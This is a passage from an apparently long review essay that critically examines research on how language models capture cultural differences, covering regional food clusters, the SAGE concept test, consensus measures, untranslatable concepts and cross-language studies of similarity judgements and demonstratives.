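The ranking also has only one dimension, while the researchers sort domains by two measures. People placed national dishes near currencies, as one would expect if they considered only how much each varies. Cuisines may plausibly differ from currencies because neighbouring countries share ingredients and cooking styles, but this explanation comes from the researchers' own account of food, not from the ranking.

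### Why food looked like currency

MBZUAI reports that all eight models represented food like currency, with high variation and no shared structure. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models learned national foods as separate, stereotyped labels. MBZUAI also reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, represented all countries as alike in every domain. The two statements can't both be literally true if GPT-2 is one of the eight, but under either one, no model represented food correctly.

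Participants disagreed with the models most clearly on convenient foods, which they expected to be similar across countries. For national dishes, the method alone could produce the error. Senegal's thieboudienne and Ghana's jollof rice are both rice dishes cooked with tomato. If the matrix counts only identical answers, as in Riabi and colleagues' study, a model that correctly names one dish for each country will show no similarity between them, even if it can give both recipes. CUNIT had the same problem because it counted festivals with different names as unrelated.

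Riabi and colleagues also found more structure in food than the ICML result suggests. They asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which foods people in 170 countries usually eat and which they can buy near home or work. They recorded the probabilities of about 3,500 foods and linked two countries if each was among the other's ten most similar. An algorithm then sorted the countries into 10 or 11 clusters, which were largely regional, such as West Africa, the Caribbean and the Middle East. The clusters had a modularity of about 0.8. Modularity is 0 if links within clusters are no more common than expected by chance, and its maximum is 1.

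The two results are compatible. A graph of nearest neighbours shows which countries are most similar, even if the similarity is slight. Effective rank and the gap ratio use the whole matrix, so weak regional similarities may hardly affect them. The models may capture regional similarities between cuisines while still giving each country a mostly separate set of foods.

Some of the clusters look like former empires. One of Llama's maps puts Haiti, Madagascar and New Caledonia in the European cluster with France, and groups Brazil and Portugal with Angola and Mozambique. For two countries on the same continent, the odds of sharing a cluster were 2.6 to 3.7 times as high if the same power had colonised both. Distance may explain part of this, because France's former colonies in West Africa are close to one another. Those colonies also share a language, and a model that learned about Madagascar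 from French texts could easily place Malagasy food too close to French food. That error would reflect the knowledge of a dominant culture, and a quiz about national dishes might miss it.

Riabi and colleagues found few links between clusters in their maps, and they conclude that the models overlook dishes that have spread around the world. Delivery companies report that naan and butter chicken are among the most ordered dishes in Canada and that pizza is popular in India and the United Arab Emirates. But the small number of links is weak evidence that the models overlook such dishes. If a model treated pizza as equally common in every country, all pairs of countries would become more similar by the same amount, and each country would keep the same ten nearest neighbours.

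Other studies also suggest that models learn broad similarities between countries. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' answers with human answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. The human answers fell into two groups, one for cultures from North America, Western Europe and Oceania, and the other for cultures from South America, Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. The models' answers formed similar groups, though one simple way of prompting them made the boundary less clear.

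*The Culture Within* (2026) examined the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent 75 countries inside three models. Countries that one model represented as similar were usually similar in the others too. Distances between vectors were about a quarter smaller within a world region than between regions, so region leaves most of the variation unexplained. Since the models come from different developers, the researchers think the pattern they share reflects how the training texts describe countries. A common source in those texts could also explain why different models make the same mistake about food.

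### Model size and language

Of the eight models, Llama-8B matched the people's ranking best. It scored higher than Llama-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. The 2B and 9B versions of Gemma scored about the same. The researchers conclude that instruction-tuned models stop improving with size at around two billion parameters.

Two comparisons within model families are weak evidence for such an exact figure. The test also covers only nine domains. If a model ordered them at random, its rank correlation with people's order would be above 0.7 or below −0.7 about one time in twenty, so one or two misplaced domains could decide which of two similar models does better. The paper's finding that instruction-tuned models do better than older ones is also hard to interpret because GPT-2, for instance, is both older and smaller than the other models, with only 124 million parameters.

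Still, results here did not improve steadily with model size, whereas larger models usually do better on tests of facts. Either models do not get better at capturing how cultures vary as they learn more facts, or the measure is too noisy to detect the improvement. Testing more domains and more sizes of the same model could help decide between these explanations.

All the models were open, and none had more than 70 billion parameters, so we can infer little from the plateau about the strongest current systems. The method also requires the probability of every possible answer, and Saha and colleagues note that closed models do not provide these probabilities. Researchers could estimate them by repeating each question many times, which would be laborious but possible with 1,530 questions (170 countries times nine domains).

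The researchers asked everything in English, although they believe the structures they measure should not depend on language. A model's answers often do depend on the language of the prompt. *MAKIEval* (2025) compared the cultural items that models mentioned in response to prompts in different languages. For the three larger models it tested, agreement between languages was only about 0.2. ChatGPT's answers about food agreed more between European languages, and between Japanese and Korean, than between most other pairs. A map of countries based on Korean prompts could therefore differ a good deal from one based on English prompts.

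### Recommending recipes

The researchers also tested whether models that score better on their measure help users better. Ten volunteers described their breakfast habits, and GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, played users based on these descriptions. Six models recommended recipes to the simulated users in a total of 1,200 conversations. An automated judge scored how well the final recipe suited the user and how hard the model had tried to understand the user first.

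The Llama models, which had done well on the country maps, asked better questions and recommended more suitable recipes. Gemma did worse, although it does well on older tests of factual knowledge. The researchers conclude that their measure is better than existing ones at predicting how well a model serves people from unfamiliar cultures.

This evidence is weaker than the number of conversations makes it look. A claim about which measure better predicts a model's performance is based on six models, some from the same family, and ten people's breakfasts. With so few models, one measure can beat another by ranking a single model more accurately.

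Llama may also have done well because it learned in post-training to ask users about themselves, which doesn't depend on knowing how countries resemble one another. Aya-8B, another model in the experiment, improved only when the prompt explicitly encouraged it to ask about the user's background. That prompt probably changed how Aya-8B conducted the conversation rather than its knowledge of similarities between countries. Saha and colleagues treat these as separate abilities.

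Seven of the volunteers later rated a sample of the conversations without knowing which model had produced them. Their rankings were similar to the automated judge's, which gives some reason to trust the judge. But they thought the recipes were repetitive and shallow, with many clichés and small variations on one dish, much like the stereotyped output of some writing and image tools. The best models were better than the others but still not good. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) uses a firmer standard for such tasks, comparing recipes that models adapted for another culture with adaptations by people.

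### Agreement within a country

The ICML researchers took part of their method from Cultural Consensus Theory, the anthropological way of inferring a group's shared answers. It starts with the correlation between every two people's answers. If the group has a shared view, one pattern accounts for much of the agreement, and the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is large. The strength of the consensus is that eigenvalue's share of the total:

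variance explained = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )

The group's consensus answer to a question is the average of everyone's answers, giving more weight to people who follow the main pattern closely. Someone who departs from that pattern may know the culture well but disagree with the majority.

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to ten countries and 12 topics from the World Values Survey. They asked ten models, nine of them open, to answer as someone from each country would, using six versions of the prompt, which produced 60 sets of answers per country. They then calculated one consensus for the models and another for the people.

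The table shows four of the topics. The first number in each cell is the average for five ethnically mixed countries (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States), and the second is the average for five more uniform ones (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands). "Extra agreement" is the variance explained among the models minus the variance explained among people, so a positive number means that the models agreed with one another more than people did.

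| Topic | Questions with the same consensus answer | Extra agreement among models |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% / 80% | 0.17 / 0.18 |
| Corruption | 80% / 88% | 0.23 / 0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | 0.20 / 0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% / 36% | −0.03 / −0.31 |

On religion and corruption, the models usually gave the majority's answer but overstated how much people in a country agreed. On science and technology, the models gave similar answers to one another, but these often differed from people's answers. On well-being, however, people in the more uniform countries agreed with one another much more than the models did.

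The prompts probably caused some of the extra agreement. A sensible reply to "How would someone from Peru answer?" is the typical Peruvian answer, and 60 guesses at a typical answer will vary less than the views of 60 Peruvians. The 60 sets of answers also come from only ten models, so they are not independent. Pothugunta and Lalor repeated the analysis for each prompt and each model separately and found that the topic mattered more than the prompt or the model. Larger models generally showed more extra agreement than smaller ones, so size may make a model's answers for a country more uniform.

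Answers to the well-being questions describe living conditions more than culture, and this explains the result more simply than ethnic make-up does. The questions ask how often a family has gone without food, medicine, shelter or income, or felt unsafe at home. Most of the countries with uniform answers are rich, and people there probably agreed because nearly all of them could answer "never".

A model that understates the variety within countries can also distort the similarities between them. Malaysia has a Muslim majority and large Buddhist, Christian and Hindu minorities. If a model gives Islam nearly all the probability, Malaysia will look almost identical to Saudi Arabia in religion and seem to have very little in common with neighboring Thailand, which is mostly Buddhist.

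## Abstract concepts that match only in part or not at all

Every country has a currency, so a question about currencies has a correct answer everywhere. But a word for an abstract concept, such as a kind of duty or luck, may have no good equivalent in another language, and a test question that asks for one then has no correct answer. SAGE, the test in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, includes such cases by design. It covers 210 core concepts, with questions in Chinese and Spanish.

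### Full, partial and absent matches

SAGE distinguishes concepts by how well they correspond between Chinese and Spanish. In a full correspondence, each concept has a clear counterpart, which is most common for things that people can observe. In a partial correspondence, the meanings only overlap. The Chinese word "guójiā", for example, can correspond to the Spanish "nación" (nation), which emphasises a people, or "estado" (state), which emphasises a legal and political institution, so neither can always replace "guójiā". The researchers give "yuán", roughly the affinity that brings particular people together, as an example of a cultural vacancy, a concept with no counterpart. A dictionary might offer "destino" (destiny), but they warn against treating the two as the same concept.

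Four specialists in fields such as conceptual history and applied linguistics chose the concepts. A language model suggested some of the culture-specific ones, but the specialists decided which to include, and every concept needed a definition and at least one academic source. This gives the concepts a firmer basis than those in CUNIT, which relies on English Wikipedia articles.

Each question places a concept in one of 15 scenarios, such as a film discussion, a wedding or a mourning ritual, without naming the concept. Templates in the appendix show the kinds of answers a model can choose. If two people attach different meanings to a butterfly in a poem, for example, one option is to ask what it means in the other person's culture. Other options assume that the whole world shares one meaning, or equate the symbol with something from the speaker's own culture. The researchers list this last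 option as a trap, although CUNIT rewards such comparisons. A model that learned to be polite and curious in post-training could choose to ask without knowing what butterflies symbolize in either culture, so SAGE probably measures tact as well as understanding.

SAGE reports scores for nine categories of concept, such as ethics and everyday life, but not for the three kinds of match. It therefore doesn't show whether models do worse on "yuán" than on "guójiā". That comparison would have been its most direct contribution to the question.

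### The scores and the chance level

SAGE has 2,830 multiple-choice questions, 920 true/false questions and 780 short-answer questions, which experts graded from 0 to 100. These add up to 4,530, but probably include only 3,165 different questions. The total combines a first set of 1,365 questions with an expanded set of 3,165. The expanded set has exactly 100 more questions than the first in every category and language, so it most likely contains the first.

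The researchers tested seven models from 2025 or earlier. They first gave the models no help, then added a one-sentence definition of the concept, and finally a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ on it. Each cell of the table shows the Chinese score, then the Spanish score. A perfect score is 1. "Society" covers social systems and institutions, and "metaphysics" covers beliefs about the ultimate order of the world.

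| Model | Average, no help | Society, no help | Metaphysics, no help | Average with definition | Average with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "LLaMA2.5-7B" | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.31 / 0.28 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.05 | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.15 / 0.06 | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.61 |
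| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 / 0.32 | 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.89 / 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 / 0.25 | 0.41 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.35 | 0.85 / 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.81 |

The best unaided average is GPT-4o's 0.41 in Chinese, which the researchers describe as only marginally above chance. They don't state the chance level, but the mix of questions gives an estimate. Suppose that each multiple-choice question has four options and that guessing earns nothing on short answers:

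chance level = 0.625 × ¼ + 0.203 × ½ + 0.172 × 0 ≈ 0.26

The researchers do not say how many options there are. Guessing would score 0.31 with three options and 0.23 with five. GPT-4o did clearly better than guessing in each case, but eight of the 14 unaided averages are below 0.26, and the lowest are far below it.

A score of 0.04 is much lower than random answers would earn, although the researchers call it "near-random". If half the true/false statements are true, a model that answered "true" to all of them and skipped everything else would score about 0.10. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted missing answers as wrong. A model that guessed whenever it answered would then score 0.04 if it gave a usable answer to about 15% of the questions. The traps may also have lowered the score, since 83% of the multiple-choice and true/false questions contain one, and a model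 that is reliably misled by them does worse than one that guesses.

The name of the lowest-scoring model is also wrong, since Meta never released a Llama 2.5. Elsewhere the researchers write "LLaMA2.7B", so they may mean Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. The next two models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, have unaided scores that differ by at most 0.02 in every category and both languages, even though they come from different companies and one is almost twice the size of the other. Such close agreement is unlikely unless something in the questions or the scoring determined which answers counted.

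### Institutions and metaphysics

The researchers conclude that models handle institutions fairly well but fail on metaphysics, for which they report an average of 0.05 across models. However, their table lists 0.22 for metaphysics, only 0.04 below the average of 0.26 for society. Everyday life, which includes food, clothing and housing, also averages 0.22, and the highest category is modernity and individuality at 0.28. These scores are not what one would expect if concepts simply became harder for models as they became more abstract.

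The gap between society and metaphysics scores varies widely by model. In Spanish, Qwen3-14B scored 0.43 on society and 0.14 on metaphysics, a gap too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4o's gap was 0.06 in Chinese and 0.04 in Spanish, which could easily be chance with about 200 questions per category. In Chinese, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B did better on metaphysics than on society.

The effect of language is also mixed. Four of the seven models had higher unaided averages in Spanish than in Chinese. The researchers report that models did 15% to 60% better in Chinese, which is true of DeepSeek-R1 but not of those four.

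### What the definitions added

Explaining the concept had the largest effect in SAGE. A one-sentence definition raised GPT-4o's score in Chinese from 0.41 to 0.85, and a detailed explanation raised it to 0.91. The researchers infer that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it unless someone points out the concept.

However, the definition both identifies the concept that the scenario is about and supplies a fact about it. The researchers could have separated these effects by giving only the name, "yuán". If the score had risen just as much, the model must already have learned what the word means. The detailed explanation is even weaker evidence that the model already knew the concept, because it describes the difference that the question asks about. A good reader could use it without any earlier knowledge, as with CUNIT's feature lists.

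The gains suggest that bad formatting alone does not explain the low scores. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 0.11 to 0.48 in Chinese when given the definition, and one sentence about a concept would not normally teach a model how to format its answers.

A later use of SAGE makes all these scores hard to trust. *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 93% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model half the size of the Qwen model in the table, and between 80% and 90% for the other small open models. Extra help cannot account for the difference, since Qwen2.5-14B reached only 0.75 with a full explanation. A change in how the researchers collected or graded the answers seems more likely. The two papers share three authors from Huawei, but *C-Mining* doesn't discuss the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, SAGE is poor evidence that models either lack or have mastered abstract concepts.

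### Concepts without a faithful counterpart

Even a flawless version of SAGE would have to define a correct answer for a concept like "yuán". In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue that some concepts have no faithful match, and that tests penalize models for failing to find one. Their main example is the Mandarin phrase "xīnkǔ le", which acknowledges someone's hard work and is often translated as "good job". A manager can say it to an employee, a colleague to a colleague, or a customer to a courier, and people also use it ironically.

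Thompson and colleagues summarised each word in a single embedding, whereas Hsieh and Lian propose computing one for every sentence in which a phrase occurs. They call the resulting set of points a usage cloud. Similar uses give nearby points, so the cloud of "xīnkǔ le" should have a separate region for each of its four uses.

A translation is then a map that sends every point in the Chinese cloud to a point in the English one. To be faithful, it has to meet two conditions. The centres of the clouds must coincide, or nearly so, which means that the typical uses match. The order of neighbours must also survive: if the manager's use was closer to the colleague's than to the ironic one, the same should be true after translation. Let d be the distance between the centres, r the average change in neighbours' ranks, and ε and δ the largest values of each that we would accept. Two expressions are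 unalignable if every possible map has

max(d / ε, r / δ) > 1

so that at least one of the conditions always fails.

The definition requires the map to send every use of "xīnkǔ le" to an actual use of "good job". Without this requirement, one could shift the whole Chinese cloud until its centre matched the English one, and both conditions would hold perfectly. If English speakers use "good job" in only one way, all four Chinese uses land close together, and the differences between them are lost even though the centres may still coincide. Most translation tests would not detect this loss, because they compare a model's output with one or a few reference translations. A model that always writes "good job" gets full marks if the references use the same phrase.

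Hsieh and Lian expect the same problem with grammatical politeness and with verb forms that mark how the speaker knows something, since many languages have neither. It can also arise within one language when a word's meaning changes over time. The Mandarin word "qíng" now means feeling or affection, but in classical texts it mostly meant the facts of a situation, so no single English word translates it in both periods.

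Whether two expressions count as unalignable depends on the limits ε and δ, for which Hsieh and Lian propose no values. With strict enough limits, even everyday equivalents such as "beautiful" and "beau" would count as unalignable. It also depends, as they accept, on which model computes the embeddings. Their picture of the cloud for "xīnkǔ le" uses invented points, so they have not shown that their example is unalignable in any real model.

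### Evidence, predictions and more data

Hsieh and Lian's measurements concern whole languages. In one evaluation, Gemini-2.5-Flash translated ten sentences between English and each of 204 languages. The quality of its translations from English varied significantly with the other language's family and available resources, but not with its script. Family and resources had identical effect sizes in separate analyses. Related languages often have similar amounts of text online, so these results don't show which of the two matters.

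Another evaluation used 96 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 0.70 on language isolates, which have no known relatives, 0.55 on Indo-European languages and 0.29 on Papuan ones. Hsieh and Lian suggest that scores may fall as a language's structure differs more from those of the languages a model has learned best. The high score for isolates does not fit this explanation well, and the puzzles' makers point out that the amount of available text could explain part of the pattern.

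Hsieh and Lian also examined how nine models internally represent Yami, an endangered Austronesian language spoken on an island off Taiwan. In all nine, Yami text produced activity most similar to that produced by related languages, such as Filipino and Cebuano. They then tried to improve translation by restricting part of the training to the neurons that seemed specific to Yami, but this worked no better than using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They take this as a first sign that a model can represent a regularity without being able to use it. However, a language's similarity to Yami also correlated strongly with how much text it has online (0.88 across 16 languages), and the experiment did not test any particular concept.

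Hsieh and Lian's claims most relevant to concepts are still predictions. They expect models to translate informal Mandarin worse than formal Mandarin, even though the web is full of informal text. They also expect that more data alone will not remove the distortion, but they acknowledge that their evidence does not rule out that it will.

That reply is plausible for models, but no amount of text will give English a common phrase with all four uses of "xīnkǔ le". With enough examples, a model could learn to write "thank you for your hard work" in one situation and a sarcastic "nice going" in another, as a human translator would. The lack of a one-to-one match need not stop a model from learning the concept.

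### Missing counterparts inside models

Models seem to represent some words as having no close equivalent in another language. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, tested this on emotion adjectives, using models trained on Korean and English. They had 19 Korean words with no one-word English translation and 27 English words with no one-word Korean translation. For each of these "gap words", and for more than 200 ordinary words in each language, they measured the similarity to the nearest word in the other language.

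Across 4,000 comparisons for each language, using different models, layers and samples of words, gap words tended to have more distant neighbours than ordinary words in 94% of comparisons for Korean and 97% for English. A classifier that combined these measurements flagged 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but also a fair number of ordinary words. Given a random gap word and a random ordinary word, it would rate the gap word as more likely to be a gap 81% of the time in Korean and 76% in English.

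Jung and colleagues count a word as a gap even if the other language can express it with a phrase. "Lovesick", the English gap word that their classifier missed, has no one-word equivalent in their Korean data, but Koreans can presumably describe the feeling. Gap words may also be rarer than other words, which would make their embeddings less reliable. Still, a model that only matched every Korean word to its nearest English label would not show this difference between gap words and the others.

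Zeng and colleagues used a similar idea to find culture-specific terms automatically. They embedded the titles and opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles in English, German, Japanese, Chinese, French and Spanish, then grouped similar articles. Articles on topics like apples and mathematics tended to be grouped across languages. "Jianghu", which they describe as a social and moral order in ancient China, was grouped with other Chinese terms.

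In their plots, the selected terms cluster by language and the rejected terms are mixed together. But the selection rule almost guarantees this, because it keeps only groups in which more than 80% of the articles are in one language. A translation test gives better evidence. Translating terms into English moved the embeddings of the selected terms further than those of ordinary terms in all five other languages. Language professionals also rated the selected terms as more culture-specific than terms from an earlier collection.

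Zeng and colleagues also used the terms to generate 50,000 questions and answers. Training on these raised Qwen3-32B's score on the hard version of *CulturalBench* from 44.6% to 47.0%, while using random Wikipedia terms instead lowered it to 43.3%. The changes are small, but they suggest that the clusters contain cultural knowledge as well as noise.

A separate cluster for "jianghu" may be a good sign, because it may mean that the model distinguishes a Chinese idea from a foreign one. But if the honggaitou clustered with Chinese wedding terms, far from the bridal veil, the model might not have captured the role that the two share. All six languages are well documented, so the method has not yet been tested on concepts from cultures with little text online.

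### What a low score can mean

A wrong answer about "yuán" may mean that the model has not learned the concept, or that the test required a counterpart that doesn't exist. Giving a skilled person the same task helps distinguish these explanations, because the person faces the same gap between the languages.

*On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (Wang and Di, 2026) compared machine and human Japanese translations of 500 passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel. Sixteen Chinese and Japanese judges scored translations by eight models and a published human translation, without knowing which was which. The human translation averaged 4.27 and the models averaged 3.64, with the best model at 3.89. The lack of Japanese counterparts for some Chinese concepts cannot explain that gap, because the human translator faced the same problem. The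 human translation set a high standard, though, since the translator had revised it four times over nearly fifty years.

The models scored 0.52 points below the human translator on passages about objects such as clothing and food, and 0.83 points below on passages about social customs such as etiquette and forms of respect. "Xīnkǔ le" involves the same kind of social meaning. The larger gap on social customs supports Hsieh and Lian's view of where models lose the most meaning. It also shows that a person can preserve more of this meaning than the models did.

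The judges disagreed on what makes a good translation, so the same choice by a model can score well with one group and badly with another. Professors gave the human version 4.52 for readability, but students gave it 3.70, less than they gave some of the models. In interviews, the professors said they valued language suited to the period of the novel, while the students preferred text that was easy to read. Chinese judges cared more about faithfulness to the original culture, and Japanese judges cared more about what suits Japanese readers.

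Test makers can allow for such disagreement. Hsieh and Lian propose measuring how often a model departs from native speakers' most common answer, then subtracting the rate at which the speakers disagree among themselves. If the model departs from that answer on 40% of the questions and the speakers' disagreement rate is 30%, its error score is 0.1 rather than 0.4. Hsieh and Lian also recommend accepting "no faithful translation" as an answer. CUNIT offered only two candidates, so a model that correctly judged that neither matched would still have had to pick one.

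## Whether models organise everyday concepts as people in different cultures do

People can judge whether a lizard is more like a snake or a hammer without instruction or knowledge of a foreign custom, so everyday concepts like these allow a fairer comparison between people and models. They also rule out unfamiliar words as an explanation for a model's mistakes, since the words appear many times in even a small model's training data. Tests of these concepts examine which things a model treats as similar, which examples of a category it treats as typical, and whether its answers differ between languages in the way that people's answers do.

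### Tools and reptiles

An early comparison covered 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) used three tasks to estimate how similar these 30 things seem to people. The first drew on an older study in which Dutch-speaking students in Belgium listed features of each thing and four raters checked which features applied to which things. Things that shared many features counted as similar. In the second, 18 American online workers saw one word at a time and chose which of two others was closer to it in meaning. In the third, ten American workers rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs on a seven-point scale.

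From each task, the researchers drew a three-dimensional map of the 30 things, with similar things close together. They compared the maps by Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and resizes one map until it fits another as closely as possible:

agreement = 1 − (squared distances that remain between matching points) / (squared distances of the points from their centre)

The result is 1 if the maps have the same shape and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.96 between the map from the Belgian feature lists and the map from the American word choices, and 0.84 between the Belgian map and the one from the American ratings. It was 0.72 between the two American maps.

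The researchers then gave the same tasks to GPT-3, a closed model from OpenAI. The table shows how well each of its maps agreed with each human map.

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human word choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Word choices | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3 matched people well on two tasks and poorly on the third. Its map from the ratings also agreed with its other maps at less than 0.5, so the way it organised the same 30 things depended on the question. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable conceptual "core" that they use in every task. A language model computes its representation of a word from the surrounding text, including the instructions, and may have no such core.

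But the ratings account for most of the difference. GPT-3's feature lists and word choices agreed with each other (0.72) as closely as the two American maps did. GPT-3 may have had stable concepts but been bad at using a seven-point scale. Asking models to reason step by step brought some closer to people and made some more consistent across tasks, but none became as consistent as people.

The study is weak evidence that people in different cultures share a conceptual structure. The Belgians did only the feature lists and the Americans only the other two tasks, so culture and task varied together. The items also make high agreement easy, because any two maps with the tools at one end and the reptiles at the other will fit each other well, and Belgians and Americans use much the same tools. The list leaves out words for food and drink, where Thompson and colleagues found the clearest effect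 of culture.

### Whose judgements count as human-like

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They tested GPT-3.5 with written descriptions of objects and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 with photographs. Each model picked the odd one out of three objects 4.7 million times, across a set of 1,854 objects.

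An algorithm then scored every object on 66 dimensions, choosing the scores to predict which objects a model would group together. The researchers could give most dimensions a simple label, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". They also applied the algorithm to people's choices, and found that 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension.

People also relied on colour and shape, with separate dimensions for "red" and "tubular" that the models lacked. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, for instance by separating fruit from vegetables. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap across some 4,400 words. Models trained only on text resembled people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on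 sensory and movement-related features.

The human choices came from *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, which contains answers from 12,340 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Du and colleagues describe these workers as "tech-savvy English-speakers" who chose to take part, but argue that this matters little because judgements of relative similarity are consistent across demographic groups. They did not compare the models with speakers of any other language, so "human-like" here means similar to the pooled judgements of one online, English-speaking group.

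In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), members of Suresh's team, compared 77 open models with the same people. They tested the models on 128 of the objects and used the Procrustes method to compare the models' maps with the people's. The best agreement was only about 0.5, well below what GPT-3 achieved on tools and reptiles with two of its tasks. This supports the suspicion that the shorter list was easy.

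The strongest predictor of agreement with people was whether a model had been post-trained to follow instructions. Larger models also agreed more with people, but size was not a significant predictor once the researchers accounted for the models' other features. The researchers lacked the information to test whether the mix of languages in the training text mattered.

### The average person and the range of people

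Pooled judgements hide a lot of disagreement. In the odd-one-out task, even the best possible prediction could match only about 67% of people's individual choices, because people gave different answers to the same question. The human standards in the tests described earlier also hide disagreement, because CUNIT had one annotator for each setting and the 80 people who ranked domains by how much they vary served as a single standard for the models.

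*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives good evidence that such differences reflect different concepts rather than just slips of attention. The researchers asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. They asked each question twice, and people repeated their answer 88% of the time. After grouping people who answered alike, allowing for this level of inconsistency, they estimated that the population holds at least ten to thirty versions of common concepts. Participants were mostly unaware of this variety and expected others to agree with them more often than they did.

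Marti and colleagues also report that two people agreed only 50% of the time on average, and 33% for one concept. When a question has two options, the share of pairs whose answers match can hardly fall below 50%, so these figures must measure something stricter than matching answers to one question. The groups are better evidence of real differences than these figures are.

A model can therefore match the average answer without reflecting how people's answers vary. Suppose 60% of a population gives one answer and 40% another. A model that always gives the first answer agrees with the majority but never with the other 40%. To match the spread of answers, it would have to give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. To match people in several cultures, it would also have to adjust these proportions for each culture.

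Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether models reproduce the spread within one population. People had chosen a colour for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", on two occasions. If everyone had the same vague association with a word, one person's two choices would differ as much as two people's choices do. In fact, people stayed closer to their own earlier choice than to other people's. The researchers measured the size of this gap:

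diversity = average of |difference within a person − difference between people| / √2

The researchers simulated 150 people with each model, either by making its output more random or by changing the text before the question. Some of these texts described a person's race, gender, home town and job. No model came near the human score of 15.8. Unrelated or scrambled sentences increased diversity more than the descriptions of people did, which suggests that the models made little use of the descriptions.

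Murthy and colleagues found that models trained on human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than similar models without that training. This fits with Studdiford and colleagues' finding that post-training on example answers and preferences usually brought a model closer to the pooled human map. Such training may make a model more like the average person while capturing less of the variety among real people. However, the two studies used different tests, and Murthy and colleagues tested only models with seven billion parameters.

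A narrow range of answers may not always favour the dominant culture. For the word "skin", human participants mostly chose light tones, while some models gave a wider range.

### "This" and "that" in English and Chinese

In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (April 2026) compare the spread of answers in English and Chinese. They tested demonstratives, pointing words such as "this" and "that" in English or "zhè" and "nà" in Chinese, and recruited 160 native speakers of each language.

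In one question, two people stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit on it, one near each person and one in the middle. The participant takes the role of one of them. Depending on the version, either the participant or the other person says "Eat this plate of fruit" or "Eat that plate of fruit", and the participant has to work out which plates are left. There is no single correct answer, so the researchers compared how often people and models gave each answer.

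The table shows the percentage of answers that fit the simplest reading, in which "this" is the plate at the speaker's end and "that" is the one at the far end. It includes answers that left out the middle plate. Each cell gives the result for English, then Chinese.

| Speaker and word | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen3 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
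| Participant, "this" | 76.5 / 85.0 | 80 / 80 | 48 / 54 | 64 / 68 | 38 / 18 | 20 / 24 |
| Participant, "that" | 81.5 / 52.5 | 54 / 38 | 38 / 20 | 58 / 62 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Other person, "this" | 62.5 / 86.0 | 70 / 72 | 62 / 0 | 40 / 40 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Other person, "that" | 64.0 / 53.5 | 36 / 52 | 36 / 12 | 38 / 44 | 8 / 12 | 2 / 4 |

English speakers clearly distinguished "this" from "that" when they were speaking, but about a third of them kept to their own viewpoint when the other person spoke. Chinese speakers took the other person's viewpoint more readily, but about half of them took "nà" ("that") to mean a plate near the speaker.

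In all four conditions, the most common answer was the same in both languages. A test that accepted only the majority's answer would therefore have hidden the difference between English and Chinese speakers, and a model could have scored 100% without capturing any of it.

To compare whole distributions, Wang and colleagues used a chi-square test adapted to questions with several possible answers. It showed significant differences between people and models on most questions. They also calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can be written with the entropy H that Saha and colleagues used for driving rules:

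divergence = H(m) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)]

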